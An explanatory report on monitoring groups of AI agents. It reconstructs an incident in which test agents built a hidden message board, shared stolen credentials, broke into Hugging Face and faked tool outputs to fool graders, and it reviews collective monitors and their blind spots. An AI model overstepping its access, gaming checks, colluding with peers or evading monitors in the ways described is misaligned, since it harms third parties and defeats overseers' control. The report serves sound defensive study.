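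| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs, and the next day it linked them to Hugging Face |

Axios wrote that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems to have mattered more, because people at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

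OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that probing a network looks fairly normal during a hacking test. An alarm about the same behaviour from an agent that pays invoices would have been much harder to dismiss.

The responders in July treated the problem as a break-in. They closed the route the agents had used to gain control of the store and removed the credentials the agents had shared. But the new runs included the same persistent model, the same impossible tasks and a shared store, and the agents soon had a new board.

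Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The alarm of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the runs until 17:37, more than five hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools, and took control of a machine in one of the company's research clusters.

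OpenAI is the only source for this history of the warnings. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded, so no independent investigator has published an account of why the early warnings failed.

### OpenAI's claim about its guardrails

OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses for customers would have detected the incident. It ran one of them, an automated reviewer of risky actions, on a set of the agents' runs, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No chain-of-thought monitor was running on these tests.

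These are OpenAI's claims about its own products, and it calls the tests of the reviewer preliminary. They are still fairly easy to believe, because the agents stated their reasoning so openly that a competent monitor reading it should notice the problem. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

The claims are weaker as evidence about future incidents. OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitoring techniques for its investigation so that they would catch more of this kind of behaviour. Their success on this incident is therefore little evidence that they would catch one that looks different. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters especially for the classifiers that block hacking. OpenAI says these would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym, but an agent that takes the test honestly also has to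 attack a program. The classifiers would therefore probably flag many honest runs and give little help in finding the agents that had gone outside the test.

An alert also has to lead to action, and the one in June did not. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have helped in June if someone had classed the alert as severe.

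### Reconstructing what the group did

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They used about $400,000 of AI at OpenAI's expense, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 traces they examined, even though OpenAI had already identified the group to examine.

The extra visits changed their findings. OpenAI first gave them about 285 traces, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. From these, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects. On their third visit they had nearly 1,200 traces from agents that had used the board, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent, a major coordinator whose work they had already been looking at. A company that examines only its most suspicious traces could easily make the same kind of mistake.

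The record of the board had 1.2 million entries, mostly because agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some that nobody could classify. The traces were harder to use because many ran to millions of tokens and they lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate these times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up. A log with times and provenance for every step would have spared them this work.

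To estimate how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had traces for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the traces had small gaps, though, so they estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of what those agents did there. Agents had also exchanged information through other parts of the store, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face, which the record of the board didn't cover. Wijk and colleagues think these channels carried only a small share of the messages.

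In at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the record by making a tool appear to return something it hadn't. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, part of the effort to fool the imagined grader. They found no sign of anything larger, but point out that skilful falsification might not be detectable.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered traces in the data OpenAI supplied. The two reports may refer to different logs, but it isn't clear from either one. The agents showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, and several wrote in it about how well the falsified results had worked. In those traces, the reasoning was a more reliable record of what had happened than the log of actions.

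People could read only a tiny part of this material, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The search for falsified results missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified some, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

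Bias may have been a bigger problem than carelessness, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one trace, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analyst to check, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

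Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that it lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no team of people could have covered the same material in six days.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of their decisions during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

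### Were the agents easier to monitor because there were many of them?

The incident supports doubts that many agents are easier to oversee than one. OpenAI treated the runs as separate because it had set them up that way, and its timeline lists no alarm between 8 and 19 July that showed otherwise. The plans were also spread across several traces. In one experiment, an agent thought of a way to learn more about the grader. PHASEONE[big] read the early results a day later and appointed a series of organisers, who recruited a volunteer, and about half a dozen other agents gave the volunteer technical help. Someone who read only the volunteer's trace would have seen a strange act near the end of a run, but not most of the events that led to it.

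The agents also changed each other's behaviour in ways that a test of one agent could miss. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Tested alone, the first agent might have appeared to respect its limits.

The agents also didn't report each other. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' traces and found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, but none of them tried. Some saw no way to do it, and some decided that it wasn't their task. Other agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, but they left without telling anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI had not asked the agents to watch each other. An agent with that job and a way to contact a person might have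 behaved differently, although one that shared its peers' model and goals might also have made excuses for them.

Supporters of many-agent systems can cite the 70,000 messages and files as evidence that such systems are easier to monitor. The agents had to write down their requests to each other, and they used something close to English. With the full set of traces, Wijk and colleagues could follow almost any message back to the agent that wrote it and read that agent's reasoning.

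The messages were "close to English" but took some effort to read. The first one on the main board read "HELP", named a program and a flaw, and added "NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". The message meant that the target program never used the output of its faulty part, so the flaw couldn't reveal the flag. Other agents understood such messages at once, probably because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks, but people usually needed the surrounding traces to understand them. The files were harder to read because most were compressed, and the investigators could decode only about three quarters of the 5,855 they identified.

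The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about avoiding human attention, and did so only weakly. A group that expected people to read the board could have written in code or moved to another channel. The incident therefore suggests that a group that isn't careful to hide leaves plenty of readable evidence, which is encouraging but not very surprising.

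All this evidence also helped only afterwards, when people looked at it, though looking earlier would not have been difficult. The part of the store that contained the board held about 20 million entries by the time OpenAI copied it, and 18.8 million of them were not messages. Wijk and colleagues' first impression was that less than 5% of those 18.8 million came from ordinary use, and most of the rest seemed to come from agents trying to cheat. A simple program that compared the entries with a list of normal package requests would have flagged many of them without reading any agent's reasoning. A monitor of individual agents would have had to work through traces of several million tokens each.

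Even a mediocre per-agent monitor would probably have caught some of the agents, because hundreds of them openly discussed an attack in their reasoning. But a monitor would still have needed their messages to discover that they were working together, and for whom. The incident is good evidence for monitoring both the agents and whatever they share, but it doesn't show how well either kind of monitor performs, because OpenAI wasn't running either on these tests.

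### Copies without roles

The incident does not test the bounded agents that Hyland and colleagues propose. Every ExploitGym agent had the general abilities of its model, a virtual computer to experiment on and the task of breaking into something. Some had enough budget to run for days. The agents invented the roles that appeared on the board, and any agent could take up almost any of them. PHASEONE[big] could become a coordinator just by sending assignments.

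A contract might have helped a great deal. The agents needed the store only to download packages, so the contract could have limited them to requesting packages from a fixed list. Separate software could have rejected any other request, and the first attempt to leave a note would have been a clear violation.

Dividing a system into roles doesn't remove the services that its agents share, though. The invoice company's reader and payer may both get their software from the same store, which the company could easily leave off its map of channels. The agents in July started their board using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A designer who had given each agent the smallest standard set of permissions could have made the same mistake as OpenAI.

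The incident doesn't show that a single agent would have been safer either. On 8 May, an agent in training got a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get out to the internet through the store, without help from any other agent, and failed. On 12 May, another agent left the first note there, requesting a missing file.

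## Monitoring the group as a whole

The easiest way to monitor a group is to count something across all its members. In July, a count of unusual requests to OpenAI's shared store would probably have exposed the message board without anyone reading the agents' reasoning. A count would also stop the invoice company's three payers from sending one supplier $12,000.

### A running total across agents

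To enforce the daily limit, a monitor needs the supplier number, amount and date of every payment. It keeps one total per supplier and lets a new payment through if

$$T + a \le 10{,}000$$

where *T* is the supplier's total so far that day and *a* is the new payment. The first two payments of $4,000 bring the total to $8,000. The third would bring it to $12,000, so the monitor holds it until a person approves it.

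The monitor has to update the total before it releases each payment. Otherwise, if all three payers ask at the same moment, it could read the total as zero for each of them and approve all three payments. Ordinary databases prevent this by handling such requests one at a time.

This monitor makes practically no mistakes if every payment passes through it and every supplier has only one number. A fraudster with two supplier numbers gets two daily limits. The monitor also enforces only the daily limit, so it would allow payments of $9,000 a day to a fake supplier for a month.

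Statisticians use a similar total for evidence that is weak on its own. Their cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t)$$

Here *e* is positive if the latest activity looks more like an attack than like normal use, and negative if it looks more normal. Suppose the alarm goes off at 5. Ten slightly suspicious periods that each add 0.5 will trigger it, although none would alone.

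*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested this on attackers who use many accounts to map a web service. Each account makes three ordinary requests, but together the accounts can find out, for example, which ticket numbers exist. The invoice company could face the same problem if it let suppliers' agents look up orders online. In the tests, the monitor saw only the requests and the service's answers, which is about all a company can see of agents it doesn't own. The 440 tests used 10 to 10,000 accounts, controlled by simple scripts, not language models.

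| Method | Detection of two attack types used in training | Detection of five new attack types | False alarms in 160 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with normal traffic and known attacks | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 2 |
| CUSUM with several kinds of evidence | 48.8% | 21.5% | 1 |

Despite its perfect score, the method in the first row is nearly useless against new kinds of attack. CUSUM did better on these but still missed about four in five.

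The version that used several kinds of evidence caught no attacks by groups of 10 or 100 accounts, but caught 60 of 70 attacks by groups of 10,000. At that size it raised no false alarms in 40 harmless runs, though with so few runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 7%. The other methods did not improve steadily as the groups grew, so a larger group isn't always easier to detect.

Tavakkoli and colleagues also point out that if the attackers' requests have exactly the same pattern as normal ones, a monitor that sees only requests and answers can do no better than chance, however good its statistics. The company would then have to ask for more information, such as proof of who owns each account, or reveal less in its answers.

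### Reading several traces together

Adding up a total wouldn't reveal the bank-account fraud built from three innocent requests. A monitor would have to read all three agents' traces, line them up by time and recognise the plan. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes using a language model for this. The model examines single actions, exchanges between agents and longer paths through the system, and can intervene if it finds a problem such as collusion.

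The monitor first has to receive the three relevant traces together. If a company sorted 1,200 traces at random into groups of ten and gave each group to a monitor, those three would end up in the same group about once in 20,000 tries. Grouping the traces by supplier would work far better, but only if all three mention the same supplier.

Companies can also split up the evidence of a problem by assigning different teams to monitor different agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a customer service department with 45 agents in three groups of 15, each monitored by a different team. Every group can look normal to its own team while the 45 agents together show a problem.

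*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the researchers attacked one agent in a team of six and compared the team's state, represented as lists of numbers, with a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the combined state changed by 52%. The 52% figure depends heavily on how the researchers combined the states. If they had joined the six lists end to end, the combined change could not have exceeded 3%. The experiment is a reason to look at the whole team, but the 17-fold difference may not mean much.

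A monitor can also question the agents instead of reading their traces. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals and turn the answers into a single number for the whole group. Their monitor raises an alarm when this number leaves the range

$$\mu \pm k\sigma$$

where μ is its average over a reference period, σ is its usual variation and *k* sets how sensitive the monitor is. If *k* is 3 and the number varies in the standard bell-shaped way, about 0.27% of checks will raise a false alarm. A company that checked every hour would get about two a month.

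The hard part is choosing the reference period. If the company always compares its agents with how they behaved in January, it will get alarms when they learn about new suppliers and prices. If it compares them with the last few weeks, normal learning causes few alarms, but a harmful change that happens slowly enough can become part of the baseline. Helm and colleagues prove this weakness for their own method, under simplifying assumptions, and suspect that the same trade-off applies to every monitor.

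Their main experiments used five language-model agents. They also simulated up to 100,000 agents without a language model and monitored a panel of 100. In some of these simulations, false answers reached more than half the agents without raising more alarms than usual. The alarm also doesn't identify the agent that caused the change. The invoice company could reduce the problem by keeping a fixed baseline for behaviour that should never change, such as which agents contact the bank.

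### Who contacts whom

Graph-based detectors treat each agent as a point and each channel as an arrow. *G-Safeguard* (2025) describes one that takes the agents' messages and the map of channels and, after each round, estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. Its graph neural network combines the numbers that represent an agent with those of its neighbours. An approver that suddenly vouches for an unknown supplier may look normal on its own but suspicious if the matcher made the same odd claim a round earlier.

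G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces XG-Guard, which learns only from runs without attacks and scores agents by how unusual they are. It also scores individual words, so a reviewer can see why it flagged an agent, and then cuts the flagged agent's links to the others.

Shi and colleagues compared these detectors with their own system, SAIGuard, and with BlindGuard, which also needs no examples of attacks. Most of their tests used eight agents, connected in one of four ways, and three instances of an attack. In the "poisoned memory" tests, the attacker planted false material where agents look up information.

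| Defence | Successful attacks, average of four types | Successful attacks with poisoned memory | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 39.7% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 3.4% | 89.8% |

The three older detectors cut successful attacks by roughly half on average but did much less against poisoned memory. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the detectors acting only after an agent has produced a harmful message. SAIGuard checks a message before the agent receives it. It uses a graph neural network to estimate how the message would affect the team, and if the result looks abnormal, it blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it. Handling individual messages also avoids cutting off whole agents, which can stop the team's work if the flagged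 agent is the orchestrator.

These are the developers' own results, and the invoice company should not expect the same performance. In the poisoned memory test, SAIGuard caught 99% of harmful messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. If half the messages in that test were harmful, its false alarm rate was about 1.7%. In the invoice company's month of 10,020 runs, 20 of them harmful, a monitor with those rates would raise about 165 false alarms and 20 correct ones.

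Shi and colleagues also tested SAIGuard with 20, 50 and 80 agents, and it allowed fewer successful attacks than XG-Guard at every size. The group that attacked Hugging Face was 15 times the size of the largest of these teams.

In all these tests, the researchers planted the attacks. According to *CatchBench* (2026), earlier evaluations of graph detectors for agents focused on attacks rather than ordinary failures, such as an agent relying on out-of-date information. An invoice company probably has many more ordinary failures than attacks. *CatchBench* covers these failures and tests simplified versions of G-Safeguard and a similar detector on them.

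A graph detector also depends on the map of channels. The three payers who together exceed the daily limit never contact each other, so the graph shows no links between them. In July, the official map would have had no links between any of the agents. Adding the shared store would have linked every agent to every other, which is hardly more informative. Tavakkoli and colleagues found that information about which accounts used which parts of the service made one of their detectors worse. Removing it raised detection from 8.2% to 28.9%, but caused one false alarm in 160 harmless runs.

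*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares each agent's activations with the average for normal agents, so it does not need the map. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually lacks. Because the method checks each agent separately, it is also likely to miss harm that the agents cause only in combination.

### Sampling with stronger reviewers

Two-stage checks like Anthropic's send only part of the activity to a stronger reviewer. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend choosing that part by risk. They think most companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, so an agent that summarises meetings may get as much attention as one that checks loan applications. The invoice company could have the stronger reviewer check every payment to a new supplier, but only a few payments to suppliers it has used for years.

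When several agents each carry out part of a harm, what the company samples matters as much as how much it samples. If it reviews a random 5% of traces, it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of picking all three traces of the bank-account fraud. If it instead picks a random 5% of suppliers and reads every trace for each one, the chance is 1 in 20, for about the same amount of reading.

Random samples also show how much the initial check misses, but they work poorly for rare harms. The invoice monitor with a 90% detection rate misses two harmful runs each month, among 9,902 runs that it doesn't flag. A reviewer who checked 300 of those at random would have only a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two.

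Fixed escalation rules have another weakness. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any threshold they know about. They recommend hidden triggers that change over time, much as financial auditors don't announce which receipts they will check. A random sample is also useful because agents can't predict what it will include.

### Summaries passed up a hierarchy

A company with 1,200 agents could assign a monitor to each group of ten to summarise what the group does. A second layer of monitors would condense the 120 summaries into 12, which a person could read quickly.

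The usual objection is that summaries leave out the detail that matters. If two layers of summary each keep a crucial detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the person 64% of the time. The real figure may be lower for harm split among agents, because a monitor that sees one innocent-looking piece has little reason to mention it. Three summaries might each report that all payments were within the limit, and none would mention the $12,000. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) warns of a similar problem within one agent, where condensing a long conversation can remove subtle safety instructions. In the July investigation, an AI analyst's summary of one trace did not make a deception clear.

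Totals, counts and maximums stay exact as they pass up a hierarchy. For example, if every group reports how much it paid each supplier, the next layer can add the reports to get the exact total. This works only for quantities that someone chose in advance, so the company still needs written summaries to catch surprises. It should also keep the original traces, let reviewers at the top request them, and regularly compare some of the summaries with the traces. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence about how well they work with AI summaries.

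### Identifiers, logs and other owners

These methods work only if the monitor can tell which agent did what. Reid and colleagues call identity, logging and shared records foundational controls because other controls depend on them. Tomašev and colleagues cite Chan and others for two of the requirements: persistent agent identifiers (2024) and records for tracing a decision (2025).

They propose giving each agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier and listing it in a central directory with the owner's verified legal identity. Agents that other agents create would need an identifier too. The invoice company could then set its daily limit per owner, so a fraudster would gain nothing from a second supplier number unless they had a second shell company to register it under.

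The log should be append-only, meaning agents can add entries but not change them. To enforce this, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old payment, its code no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so another party should keep a copy of the latest code. The codes don't show whether an entry was true when an agent wrote it.

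Once agents have different owners, the best log may belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share. For the invoice company, they would look roughly like this:

| Tier | Example | What the company can see | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The company's own reader, matcher, approver and payer | Every trace and message | The company |
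| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | A purchasing platform that the company shares with its suppliers | Its own traces, and whatever the rules require others to share | The company and whoever runs the platform |
| Open: no common authority | An unknown supplier's agent that makes contact over the internet | Its own traces and the messages it receives | The company on its own side, and otherwise only collective efforts such as public standards |

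The framework helps a company see which controls it can apply alone. Reid and colleagues based it on published research and conversations with companies, and they leave each company to choose its own controls.

Companies have good reasons not to share logs. A supplier's traces may reveal its costs, and a customer's may contain personal data. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common trace format that covers the model, tools and data an agent used. They would build in privacy from the start, with rules about what companies log, who may read the logs and how long companies keep them.

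Companies can also share much less than a full trace. Suppose two customers want to know whether a supplier has charged them both for the same delivery. They could each send the platform a code calculated from the delivery number, and the platform would look for matches. If the formula were public, anyone could calculate the codes for all possible six-digit delivery numbers and work backwards, so the customers would need to share a secret key and use it to calculate the codes. This protects their data well but finds only the kind of fraud they had already thought of. If they wanted a monitor to look for new kinds, they would have to share more.

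### Controlled markets and automatic halts

Tomašev and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal for monitoring agents with different owners. They want agents to trade with each other in controlled marketplaces, with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Checked connections to the outside world, registered roles, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, automatic halts |
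| Safety of each agent | Tests before entry, resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live indicators of risk, independent human overseers, staged attacks on whole groups, tools for investigating failures |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, common standards, limits on concentrated power |

In such a market, the invoice company's agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check any action with real-world effects. A supplier's agent might have to leave a deposit before taking on an important job. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or carelessly, the deposit could go to the injured party.

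The automatic halts resemble those that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. A sudden rise in transactions might trigger them, or one group of agents taking most of the computing power. The market could first slow certain agents down or charge them more per transaction. In a serious case, it would pause everything except essential activity until someone found the problem. These gradual steps make false alarms much less disruptive than stopping the whole group every time. They also work without waiting for a person, which would have helped in July, when more than five hours passed between the last alarm and OpenAI's first attempt to stop the runs.

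Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems. A completely closed market is safe but not very useful, and every connection that makes it useful is also a way out. People may be unable to check so many actions. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful suppliers could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified agents. Whoever controls the market's central systems, whether a company or a group of agents, could turn off the protections.

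The paper proposes using several layers, which may catch what a single layer misses. If four layers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, only one action in 10,000 gets past all of them. If all four miss the same actions, one in ten does. The real figure will depend on how different the layers are, and nobody has measured it. The paper contains no experiments, and it describes many of the measures as not yet fully developed.

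### Relying on AI monitors

Several of these layers use AI to judge other AI. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same problems they miss or accept their excuses, as some of the AI analysts did in the July investigation. A monitor from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same things. Ordinary code is safer where it can do the job, as with the daily total. Reid and colleagues also recommend regular checks that the controls work. The invoice company could plant a few fake frauds each month, split among several agents, and count how many its monitor finds.

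A monitor that understands 1,200 agents may have to be a large general model, as opaque as the single system the designers wanted to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of agents may be easier to govern because people can regulate visible interactions instead of an opaque model. That advantage shrinks if people need another opaque model to follow those interactions. Hyland and colleagues worry about orchestrators for much the same reason.

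A monitor needs far less power than an orchestrator because it has to read a lot but doesn't have to pay suppliers or give agents instructions. If it can only raise an alarm or delay a payment, its mistakes will mostly waste time, although a missed fraud still costs money.

A monitor that reads every trace has access to all the company's private data and to text written by attackers. If it could also send messages freely, it would have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" and could leak all that data at once. The company should therefore limit its output to a few short fields, such as a case number, a level of urgency and a reason from a fixed list. A reviewer would then have to open the traces to understand an alarm, which takes longer but means that someone checks the monitor's judgement against the evidence.
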